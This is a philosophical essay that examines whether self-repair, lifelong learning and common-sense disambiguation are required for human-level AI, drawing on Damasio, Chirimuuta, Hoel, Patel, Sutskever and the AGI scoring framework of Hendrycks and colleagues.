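# Are self-repair, continual learning and common-sense disambiguation necessary for human-level artificial cognition?

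## The three proposed requirements and what "necessary" means

Human-level artificial cognition is a machine's ability to perform the range of mental tasks that people perform, about as well as they do. Researchers often call this goal artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it by reference to the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Writers disagree about what a machine would need to reach this level. One claim is that a machine cannot think at a human level unless it can repair its own hardware, keep learning new concepts and new emotional reactions throughout its life, and use common sense to interpret ambiguous language.

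Different sources make different parts of this claim. Niki (2018), in *AI Won't Replace Us Until It Becomes Much More Like Us*, argued that machines lacked the incremental learning that people excel at and the emotions that, in his view, people base their choices on. A columnist in ITPro's *If you're cynical about AI, I second that emotion* connected emotion with how the body maintains itself: a living cell contains its own power source, blueprint and builder, whereas a chip is made in a factory the size of an aircraft hangar. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, held that human-level programs must cope with common-sense situations, and complained that many people had redefined AI in ways that left part of the job to humans.

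### What each requirement asks for

A system repairs itself when it restores its own damaged parts or lost functions without outside help. The everyday example is a brain that keeps working after an injury, but this may be due to either recovery or redundancy. A brain recovers when it regains a lost function, as when someone loses speech after a stroke and regains some of it over the following year. With redundancy, spare or overlapping parts keep a function going when some parts fail, and nothing is repaired. An aeroplane that lands on one of its two engines has only redundancy. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes something similar in the brain's language network, which extends over large portions of the left temporal and frontal cortex. The network's regions behave much alike, and a small injury within it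 does not lead to severe or long-lasting deficits.

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, means acquiring new knowledge and skills one after another over a working life while keeping the old ones. For example, a new employee has to ask where everything is in her first week. Six months later she knows which clients pay late and which deadlines are real, and she can still do everything she learned in week one. Keeping old abilities matters as much as gaining new ones because artificial neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The claim also covers emotional reactions, meaning learned, lasting tendencies to value or avoid something, which steer attention and choice. This definition leaves open whether anyone feels them. The employee has acquired such a reaction if she once sent an invoice to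 the wrong client and has checked the address line ever since.

Common-sense disambiguation is the use of everyday knowledge to pick the intended meaning of a word, pronoun or request. Someone who hears "the ladder would not fit in the van because it was too long" knows that "it" is the ladder. If "long" is replaced with "short", "it" refers to the van. The grammar is the same, so the listener must be using knowledge of ladders and vans. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to.

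Asking people to speak unambiguously would not avoid the problem. Talking is slow, as The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* points out, so speakers say the minimum and leave listeners to infer the rest. Ambiguity also lets people reuse short, easy words. Fedorenko and colleagues mention an artificial language designed to remove ambiguity, which was too complicated for people to learn.

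### Training, weights and frozen models

The dispute about learning depends on how current AI systems acquire their abilities. A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic steps that multiply incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, add up the results and pass them on. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next.

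In training, a program feeds text to the network, compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, and computes an error. It then works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

The program repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Developers usually then train the network further by rewarding good answers. Whatever the network has learned about grammar, chemistry or ladders is stored in its weights.

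Developers then typically stop training and release a frozen model, a trained network whose weights do not change while it is in use. A conversation on Monday therefore has no effect on the weights used on Tuesday. Within a conversation, the model can still improve at a task by using information in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and the exchange so far. This is called in-context learning. If a user explains an invented filing system and gives ten examples, the model will often file an eleventh item correctly. Because the weights have not changed, the improvement is lost when the text drops out of the window.

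Engineers can work around the loss with external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases that a model writes and later reads back into its context window. This is similar to a person with severe amnesia relying on a diary, and whether it counts as learning is one of the main points in dispute.

### Performance, imitation of the brain, and consciousness

Human-level cognition is defined above by performance, so a machine could reach it by methods quite unlike the brain's. Whether the machine is conscious, in the sense of having experiences of its own, is a separate question.

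In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten cognitive faculties and judge a system by what it accomplishes, leaving open how it does so. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The list includes learning, memory and social cognition, but not self-repair. This omission is weak evidence that self-repair is unnecessary, since the list covers cognitive faculties and a defender of self-repair would say that it underlies all of them. Burnell and colleagues also think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will turn out not to matter for artificial systems.

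An earlier proposal from a group with some of the same members takes the same position. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) distills six principles from existing definitions of AGI. These principles focus on capabilities, not processes, and do not require consciousness or sentience.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a "process-centric" camp that disagrees, holding that genuine intelligence must replicate human-like cognitive processes. Some of its members also require consciousness, which the paper concedes nobody can measure directly. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that leaving processes out is a value-laden choice, because "useful" and "effective" always mean useful to someone, for some purpose. That seems right, and it is a reason not to present performance as the only standard anyone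 could care about. But whether a given machine meets a standard can still be a factual question, even if someone chose that standard for a purpose.

People who answer different questions can seem to disagree more than they do. *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2017) collects technologists' predictions of when computers will be as capable as the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match and then exceed people by 2029 in the areas where people were still better. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, predicted it would take 20 to 50 years, and thought the techniques of the day were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM Watson, named caring and empathy among the traits that might elude machines for a long time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to "as intelligent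 and as conscious as humans" and answered well over 100 years. Marcus was talking about performance, while Brooks had added consciousness. Puri could have meant either, since a machine might show every outward sign of care and feel nothing.

### Three senses of "necessary"

A feature is necessary by definition if no system without it would count as having human-level cognition. It is necessary in practice if people cannot feasibly build a system that reaches human-level performance without it. It is necessary for independence if a system needs it only because the system must work for years without human maintenance.

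Suppose engineers built a computer that diagnosed illness as well as a good physician and matched people at every other mental task, but could not repair itself. In a hospital, technicians replace its fans and drives as they fail. Its inability to repair itself does not make its diagnoses worse, so self-repair is not necessary by definition. It is not necessary in practice either, since the engineers in this example built the computer without it. But if the same computer were on an unattended thirty-year voyage to the outer planets, the first serious fault would permanently stop it from thinking unless it had enough spare parts already running. Self-repair is necessary in this case only for independence.

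Some definitions of AGI conflate these senses. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including one under which a strong AI system would be entirely autonomous and "in no way controlled or influenced by human operators". *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reserves the highest of its three levels for systems whose development no longer needs human involvement. If such a definition also rules out relying on others for upkeep, self-repair becomes necessary by definition. But most people would fail that standard too, since they depend on doctors, farmers and plumbers.

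Continual learning raises the definitional question more seriously. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information across sessions can really be called generally intelligent, and regards large context windows and outside retrieval as ways to "fake persistence". But if a requirement holds by definition alone, it determines only what to call a machine, and we cannot use it to predict what the machine will be able to do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, uses an invented verb to show how little such a label can matter. If all human thinking turned out to involve some hidden state, people might refuse to say that machines without it were thinking, and say that they merely "schmink". Chalmers replies that schminking would be in many ways tantamount to thinking, and that AI systems that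 schmink would be on a par with humans who think.

### Testing a requirement with counterexamples

To call a feature necessary for human-level cognition is to claim that every thinker at that level has it. One person or machine that thinks at a human level without the feature is therefore enough to refute the claim.

A person without the feature shows that human-level thought can exist without it. This rules out necessity by definition, but engineers might still be unable to build a machine that thinks at that level without the feature. An existing machine of that kind would rule out necessity in practice as well. Neither case bears on whether the feature is necessary for independence unless the person or machine also managed for years without help.

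If people fail without a feature, that is weaker evidence that machines need it than that people do. Chalmers separates claims about humans from claims about all possible thinkers. He thinks it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think, but he argues that a non-human thinker without senses is possible.

Neuroscientists have used the test to ask whether thought needs language. Their exceptions are people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied two such people, both stroke survivors. Michalowski recounts in *Separating logic and language* that the researchers showed them pairs of number lists and asked them to find the rule that turned one list into the other, such as reversing the digits. The patients did as well as a control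 group and could convey the rules by gesture or sketch.

In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues showed pictures of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or the reverse, to two people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. The two scored 91.0% and 84.6% when judging whether the event was plausible, against an average of 95.7% for healthy people of similar age. They scored 60.8% and 46.4% when judging whether a sentence matched the same sort of picture, against 98.3%. Yet brain scans of healthy volunteers showed that the language network was active during the picture task. Since a part of the brain can take part in a task that people are able to do without it, the fact that the brain does something a certain way is a poor argument that any system must do it that way.

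Such cases are open to dispute. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports worse reasoning in people with aphasia or delayed language. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some cases like that, because the language areas lie close to other high-level systems and one injury can damage both. So if two abilities fail together, one may depend on the other, or they may have been damaged together. Dependence is much harder to defend when one ability survives the loss of the other, and two patients can be enough evidence against it if the researchers measured both abilities well.

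### Acquiring an ability and exercising it

The main weakness of the test is that a feature may be necessary for acquiring an ability but not for exercising it afterwards. For example, an adult who loses language at sixty has already had a lifetime of learning with its help. Chalmers allows for this by asking whether a thinker must have been able to sense "at or before" the time of the thought.

Better evidence on acquisition comes from people who lacked the feature early in life. Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children of hearing parents who have little or no access to language, sometimes for years. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some aspects of their reasoning develop late. Lupyan et al. (2026) take the opposing side in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, suggesting that language may be a key ingredient in creating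 human-like intelligence.

Timing appears to matter a good deal in emotional learning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, may help people associate situations with their emotional tone. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, early damage there tends to lead to worse social conduct than later damage, perhaps because people injured later can draw on experience they gained while the region was intact. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which earlier brain damage was associated with milder effects on cognition but more severe effects on social and moral reasoning. So good judgment in an adult with damage to this region would not show that a child could do without it.

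In machines, the end of training marks a similar boundary. A frozen model solves a problem without changing its weights, but it has the ability only because training changed them earlier. Some human tasks also include learning as part of the task. Nobody does six months of the employee's job without learning something along the way. But machines, unlike people, can acquire abilities without learning them. An engineer can copy finished weights onto a second computer in minutes, and that computer then has every ability of the first.

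## The view that an artificial mind must share the brain's biology

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that human thought depends on the brain's living tissue and the constant work that tissue does to stay alive. What a brain learns consists of changes in this tissue, so it dies with the brain, and nobody can copy it into another person's brain the way an engineer copies an artificial network's weights. If this view is right, self-repair, lifelong emotional learning and common sense are one requirement, because all of them come from having a body that can fail.

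The main statement of this position is *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. They start from the common idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. A chess program pursues its programmer's goal, while an animal has its own goal of staying alive, which it pursues through homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state within limits compatible with life. In their account, feelings are the mental expression of how the body is doing and play a critical role in regulating behaviour.

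### From survival to meaning

The strongest version of this view holds that a living system must keep its energy, temperature and chemistry within narrow limits or die. Because it can die, some things are good for it and others bad, so things matter to it. On this account, emotions arise from what matters to the system and direct what it attends to and learns. This sense of relevance then determines how the system interprets an ambiguous situation.

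When a hiker runs out of water, her body starts to dry out, so water matters to her and she feels thirst. Thirst keeps her looking for green patches on the valley floor, and she will remember for years where she found a stream. When a passer-by tells her there is a spring over the ridge, she understands that he means a source of water without having to rule out a season or a coil of wire.

The argument for this view comes mostly from Man and Damasio. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes them as saying that high-level cognition grew out of resources that first served homeostasis. A robot that people keep charged, cool and in working order has no need for feelings. Man and Damasio therefore propose building robots from soft materials with embedded sensors, which could detect a cut in the skin and start repairing it. They expect such a robot to discover its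 own basic goals and find solutions that no programmer wrote. On their account, self-repair is part of the foundation for high-level cognition.

The claim about ambiguity goes further than Man and Damasio do. They come closest in *Need is All You Need* (2022), a later paper with Hartmut Neven of Google, where the three hold that sense data become meaningful when they bear on the maintenance and integrity of the system sensing them. A defender of the claim still has to extend this from sense data to sentences.

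### A network with something to lose

Man and colleagues also trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and, separately, items of clothing. In the vulnerable version, the objects could change the network's learning rate, the step size in the training rule. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it.

At regular intervals, the program decided whether to "ingest" the latest digit or reject it. It trained two simulated copies of the network on recent images, one at the current rate and one at the altered rate, and adopted the change only if the altered copy was more accurate. The researchers then made the environment unstable by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen classes, so that, for example, every zero was labelled "nine" and every nine "zero".

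With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate. The vulnerable network was only slightly less accurate up to about ten swaps per pass through the training data. At 500 swaps per pass, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell to near chance, while the vulnerable network continued to improve.

The experiment by Man and colleagues shows that a network can benefit from adjusting its learning rate to the pace of change. It is much weaker evidence that the benefit comes from vulnerability. They compared their method only with a fixed rate and a randomly wandering one, and they acknowledge that they did not test it against standard methods that adjust step sizes automatically. In their published pseudocode, the change in rate also depends on the digit the network guessed, so a misreading causes no unexpected damage and only alters which change the program tries.

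The stakes were also a rule the researchers had made up, and nothing in the network was alive. If having something to lose did help the network, then assigned and simulated stakes were enough.

### What engineers take from the brain

Most engineers who look to biology want something narrower than a machine that can die. Dhireesha Kudithipudi and a large group of co-authors set out a plan of this kind in *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines* (2022). Harrison (2022), in *Towards Acing the Turing Test*, describes the six capabilities they ask for. A lifelong learner should:

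- gain new skills without catastrophic forgetting;
- transfer what it knows to new environments;
- exploit what similar tasks have in common;
- notice for itself when the task has changed;
- tolerate conditions unlike those of its training;
- do all this without running short of storage or slowing down.

The group looked to the brain for mechanisms that could provide these capabilities. One is neuromodulation, in which chemical signals change how neurons respond and learn. According to Harrison, it helps living things avoid catastrophic forgetting, adapt to uncertain surroundings and detect changes in context. It also gives the homeostasis argument a plausible mechanism, since a chemical signal that something important has happened could make the brain learn more from the event. Another candidate is the astrocyte, a type of brain cell that supports learning by interacting with neurons. But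 Francisco Valero-Cuevas, a co-author, claims only that AI could adopt at least some of biology's mechanisms, not that it must.

Jeff Hawkins, cofounder of the brain-research company Numenta, argues that future thinking machines must include three features of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He made this argument in a 2017 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*.

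Hawkins describes three features of the brain. The first is learning by rewiring, in which neurons grow new connections on separate branches, so a pattern learned on one branch does not disturb those on the others. The second is sparse representation, in which a small share of a large group of neurons stands for each idea. If 100 active neurons out of 10,000 represent "cat", a few can die and the pattern will still mean "cat", which is redundancy rather than self-repair. The third is embodiment, by which he means learning through movement. He says a machine needs no physical body for this, because a program could "move" through the web by following links.

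Hawkins and Damasio disagree about which biology matters. Hawkins assigns emotion to the midbrain and intelligence mainly to the neocortex, and his list of three necessary features includes neither feelings nor survival. He argued that AI without those three features could label images but could not reason, plan or act creatively. Language models have since done a good deal of reasoning and planning with ordinary artificial neurons, which weakens the claim that the features are necessary in practice.

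In their essay *The hardware is the software* (2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024), Laydevant, Wright and colleagues argue that hardware and software are the same thing in human brains and bodies. They conclude that engineers should be cautious about copying biology, because chips obey different microscopic physics. They want neuroscience to identify principles of intelligence that work in any physical material. If such principles exist, a machine could use them without being alive.

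*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) defines "mortal computation", a term from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as computation that cannot be separated from its substrate, the material that carries it out. If a chip learned by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, its weights would be of little use on another chip with different quirks, and its knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. Such a machine would need self-repair much more than one with a backup. But current language models run on computers that can exchange weights freely, so mortality is a design choice, and any intelligence these models have does not depend on it.

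### Practical medium dependence

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in more detail that silicon cannot feasibly do what neurons do. She focuses on feasibility because many computations that could run on any hardware in principle cannot do so in practice. For example, nobody could build a version of Babbage's Victorian mechanical computer big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

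She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the system's known abilities.

Chirimuuta thinks the brain is practically medium dependent, meaning that no model in another medium could both reproduce all its abilities and be practical to run. Artificial neural networks run well on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its abilities. A model that included every relevant molecule might reproduce them all, but would need far too much computing power to run at the scale of a brain.

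Chirimuuta's reason for thinking that the chemistry matters is evolutionary. A person signalling to a friend across a field with one arm conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count. If the arm's angle counts, the signal conveys much more, limited by how finely the friend can judge angles. The richer code depends on what arms in particular can do, so it is hard to transfer to something else, such as a lamp. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and run, so evolution should have favoured the richer kind of code and used as many of the cell's properties as it could. A description that omits most of those properties will then miss something the brain relies on. Chirimuuta cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts, against about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

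This argument also explains why thinking and self-maintenance are so hard to separate in a brain. Neurons signal to each other by reusing chemical pathways that cells already had for staying alive. In a computer, the two are separate by design. The fan, for example, stops the chip from overheating but takes no part in the calculation.

Gualtiero Piccinini argues against Chirimuuta that neural computation does not depend on its medium, and points to the success of artificial networks as models of vision. Zoe Drayson also objects that computing means carrying out a formal system, which requires no particular material, even if the material affects how the computation is done. Chirimuuta answers that this settles little if a non-biological system would require a data centre the size of Asia.

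I think she is right that feasibility is the question to ask, but her conclusion is about copying the brain. She uses "human-like AGI" to mean a machine that has all the human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that people may wish to call intelligence. A machine with that kind of processing that matched people at their tasks would have human-level cognition as defined by performance.

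The energy argument is also incomplete, as Chirimuuta acknowledges. She leaves to future work an estimate of how much energy adding the chemistry would take, so it might only be beyond today's electricity supply, or it might be physically impossible. She also cites work in which an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

### Whether assigned stakes are enough

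A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, returns to its charger when its battery runs low. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) treats this as restoring homeostasis and compares a low battery to hunger. According to *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), Gadanho and Hallam built a richer system in 1998 with internal variables for hunger, pain, restlessness and temperature, and derived fear from collisions and anger from high restlessness.

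If self-regulation is enough for things to matter to a system, then a Roomba's battery charge matters to the Roomba. Most people would resist that conclusion, so they need to say what else a living thing has. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that an organism has its own values because its metabolism can fail and it has a stake in continuing to exist, whereas an outsider assigns a robot's values. But this is a difference in where the values come from, and two robots with identical controllers would behave alike until something broke, even if one had built itself and the other came from a factory. The paper is about whether there is a subject who experiences anything, which is a separate question from what the robot can do.

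*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes simulations from duplicates. A simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also has the relevant measurable properties and works by the relevant causal processes. For example, a grid of numbers can simulate a forest fire without burning anything, but a total artificial heart counts as a duplicate even though it is not a natural heart.

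Whether simulated hunger is more like the fire or the heart depends on what the hunger is for. A falling number that changes a robot's behaviour is enough to send the robot to its charger, but nobody knows whether the number would be enough to make the robot feel hungry.

Recent defenders are willing to work with simulations. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio (2025), restate the position in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They call an agent mortal if it can enter a state it cannot recover from and nobody resets it. To stay out of such states for long, the agent must keep its future options open, and they argue that this forces it to learn how the world works in a way that carries over to new situations. A fall in its expected chances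 of survival acts as a negative emotion. If the agent cannot resolve the problem at once, the resulting stress signals that it needs to revise what it has learned.

This is the most testable version of the chain, and Christov-Moore and colleagues cite some support for it. In one line of work, simulated agents explored freely when they had plenty of energy and went straight to food when they ran low. Other agents, whose internal body states helped select their actions, outperformed standard designs. However, they also describe a study in which vulnerability alone did not produce care. Two agents both had to regulate themselves to survive, but an agent that could only observe its partner's condition did not help. Agents helped only when their own drive included the partner's needs.

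These agents' stakes existed only in software. The paper lists ways to create them, such as blurring an agent's vision as damage accumulates or weakening its motors as its energy falls. If the results hold up, they support giving machines something to lose, but they do not show that the machines must be alive.

Not all learning needs stakes. A language model learns from its prediction errors even though its survival does not depend on them. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that current systems remain brittle in open-ended settings and are suited mainly to short tasks. That is a claim about performance, so it can be tested again on each new generation of systems.

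The step from stakes to meaning is the weakest in the argument. The thirsty hiker understood "spring" at once, but so would a companion who had just drunk a full bottle of water. Nobody's survival depends on whether "it" refers to the ladder or the van. A defender can reply that people first acquired the knowledge that settles such cases by living in vulnerable bodies. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire the knowledge another way.

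### How brains came to think

The argument as a whole has the same gap. If Man and Damasio are right that advanced thought grew out of the regulation of the body, that would explain why humans think as they do. But the origin of an ability is often a poor guide to what it requires. Writing in Mesopotamia, for example, began largely as a way to keep accounts, but people can write novels without keeping accounts. Engineers can also use silicon and build power stations, so they don't have to start from living cells with a limited energy supply, as evolution did.

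The biological origin of an ability is better evidence that a machine needs it when the machine faces the same pressures. Christov-Moore and colleagues consider machines for eldercare, disaster response and space missions, which must keep working in places that nobody can fully predict. Such a machine may well need to monitor its own condition, protect itself and learn from damage. It would need these abilities because it works without help, so the example concerns what independence requires.

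### The separate question of consciousness

Some of the biological view's appeal comes from ideas about consciousness, which the word "feeling" can introduce without readers noticing. Closer to Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* quotes Damasio as saying that feelings such as hunger and pain are conscious by nature. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) groups similar views, including those of Anil Seth and Thomas Fuchs, who tie consciousness to the self-maintenance of a living body. Even if all these views are correct, a machine without conscious experience could still match people at mental tasks.

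Hoel similarly argues that continual learning is necessary for consciousness. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions, which are based on a system's inner workings, with the system's behaviour, including what it reports. Hoel considers replacing a language model with a lookup table that lists the model's output for every possible input, which would leave the behaviour unchanged. If a theory implies that the model is conscious and the table is not, its predictions change without any change in the evidence, so Hoel treats the theory as false. If it implies that both are conscious, it must depend on behaviour alone, and no experiment could contradict it. Hoel concludes that no testable theory could imply that the model is conscious, and therefore that it is not.

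This argument may not apply to people, because they never stop learning and a fixed table cannot replace a system whose answers change with experience. In Hoel's view, it still applies to a language model that learns in context, because the earlier conversation is part of the input, and the same input always gives the same output probabilities.

Hoel's proof assumes that a testable and informative theory of consciousness exists. Without that assumption, as he acknowledges, it shows only that no such theory is available for language models. He also presents continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

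Hoel grants that language models are intelligent, but suggests that their trouble with novelty may come from a lack of consciousness, which he connects to their lack of continual learning. His proof cannot support this suggestion because it compares systems that give exactly the same answers. A lookup table that neither learns nor experiences anything therefore performs as well as the model it replaces.

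## The view that continual learning and common sense are the missing abilities

Other critics of current AI care only about what a machine can do. They think today's systems lack particular abilities, such as learning on the job or coping with unforeseen circumstances, but they would accept a machine that gained these abilities by any method, and they do not require self-repair. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, compared the mind to software and held that the hardware running it "can be quite simple". Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical abilities out of their definition of AGI because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or motors. They use a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a machine that could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself, and they say such a machine could arrive before or after AGI.

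### What an employee learns in six months

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, published the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on his Dwarkesh Podcast site. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him. Models should be good at these short, language-only tasks, but he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, and he could not find a way to make a model improve like that.

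His argument runs as follows:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A deployed model does not do this. It may improve during a session, but it starts the next one without what it learned.
3. Rewriting the model's instructions, or training it further on specially built practice tasks, does not make up for the loss.
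4. Models like this can therefore do many parts of an office job but cannot take over the job.

Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped that June, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who expected companies to automate such work within five years by collecting data on each task, even if progress stalled.

Patel supports the second premise by describing an essay he wrote with a model. The model's first four paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it the result, it made good suggestions for the next one. By the end of the session, it had lost what it had learned about his style. To support the third premise, he imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who must then play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. No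 student would learn this way, however good the notes became.

The third premise is stronger for some jobs than for others. The saxophone example works best for skills that people can't put into words, such as how to shape one's lips around a mouthpiece. But a new employee can learn from a note which clients pay late. Patel accepts that summaries work better in software engineering, where most of the relevant information is already text. Even there, he found that a coding assistant would undo a hard-won improvement if its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

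The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes this premise in a reply below the essay. His best guess is that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. Machines are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He thought some simple further training would solve Patel's podcast problems. He also thought models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused, so better learning was not yet the most important improvement to make.

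### Human-level cognition and economic usefulness

Even if all of Patel's premises are true, his conclusion is about employment rather than human-level cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues separate the two questions. They point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent, and they use "replacement AI" for a machine that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. A machine might also think as well as a person but cost too much to use in that person's job.

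To support a claim about human-level cognition, Patel's argument also needs the premise that getting better at a job over several months is one of the mental tasks people perform. The new employee's first six months make this hard to deny. A person with severe amnesia may reason through a problem or hold a conversation, but she could not make the same progress. A machine with that limitation would fall short of people on a large class of tasks.

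If human-level cognition is defined by performance, it requires a machine to use what it found out months earlier, but this does not mean the machine must change its weights. Patel's evidence is that the alternatives to changing weights available in 2025 worked badly for him, and better ones could work well.

### How much people learn from each experience

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that he was right to stress continual learning. Sutskever's own argument is that the term AGI set the wrong target, because it suggests a finished system that can already do everything. By that standard, "a human being is not an AGI", since people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning to acquire it. He imagines releasing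 something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, who would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor partly by trial and error.

If he is right, tests of a system's existing knowledge can be misleading, because a model may have far more knowledge than any one person and still be worse at learning.

Sutskever thinks models have a more fundamental weakness, which is that they generalise much worse than people and so carry less of what they learn over to new situations. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the field, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first student because developers train them on every competition problem they can find. This may be why a model that does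 well on hard tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

Evolution could explain part of the human advantage. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but she starts with eyesight and coordination that evolution shaped over millions of years. Sutskever thinks this explanation is much weaker for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. He concludes that people probably have a better method of learning.

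A model may fail to learn on the job either because its weights are frozen or because it learns too little from each experience. Unfreezing the weights would solve only the first problem. Patel would still hire a human editor if a model needed a thousand corrections to learn what the editor learns from one.

Sutskever believes engineers can find the better method, since people prove that it exists. But he says human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could make the method harder to reproduce. This is close to Chirimuuta's worry about the brain's chemistry, although Sutskever raises it only as a possibility.

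### Long-term memory in a definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure which abilities are missing. They derived ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and the points add up to an "AGI score". A score of 100% counts as AGI.

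| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

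Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The sample questions ask the system to name someone it met yesterday, give the plot of a film the user showed it last weekend, recall the items on a grocery list, or apply a procedure the user explained earlier in the week. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) points out that both models did well on general knowledge but scored zero on every part of this ability because they were frozen.

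A long context window can hide the problem for a while, because a user can paste in everything the model needs to know. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strong ability to cover for a weak one. They argue that it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They also say that looking things up in a database is no substitute for an integrated memory. They might therefore still say that a system lacked the ability even if it answered all the memory questions correctly from its notes for months. Someone who judges only by results would have no reason to say so.

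The total depends heavily on how the abilities are combined. A simple average would give 90% to a system that scored zero on storage and perfectly on everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues admit this could be misleading, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the total zero. Reynolds suggests unequal weights, purely as an illustration, with 14% for reasoning and only 7% for storage, which would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. None of these formulas can settle whether storage is necessary, because choosing one already assumes how much storage matters.

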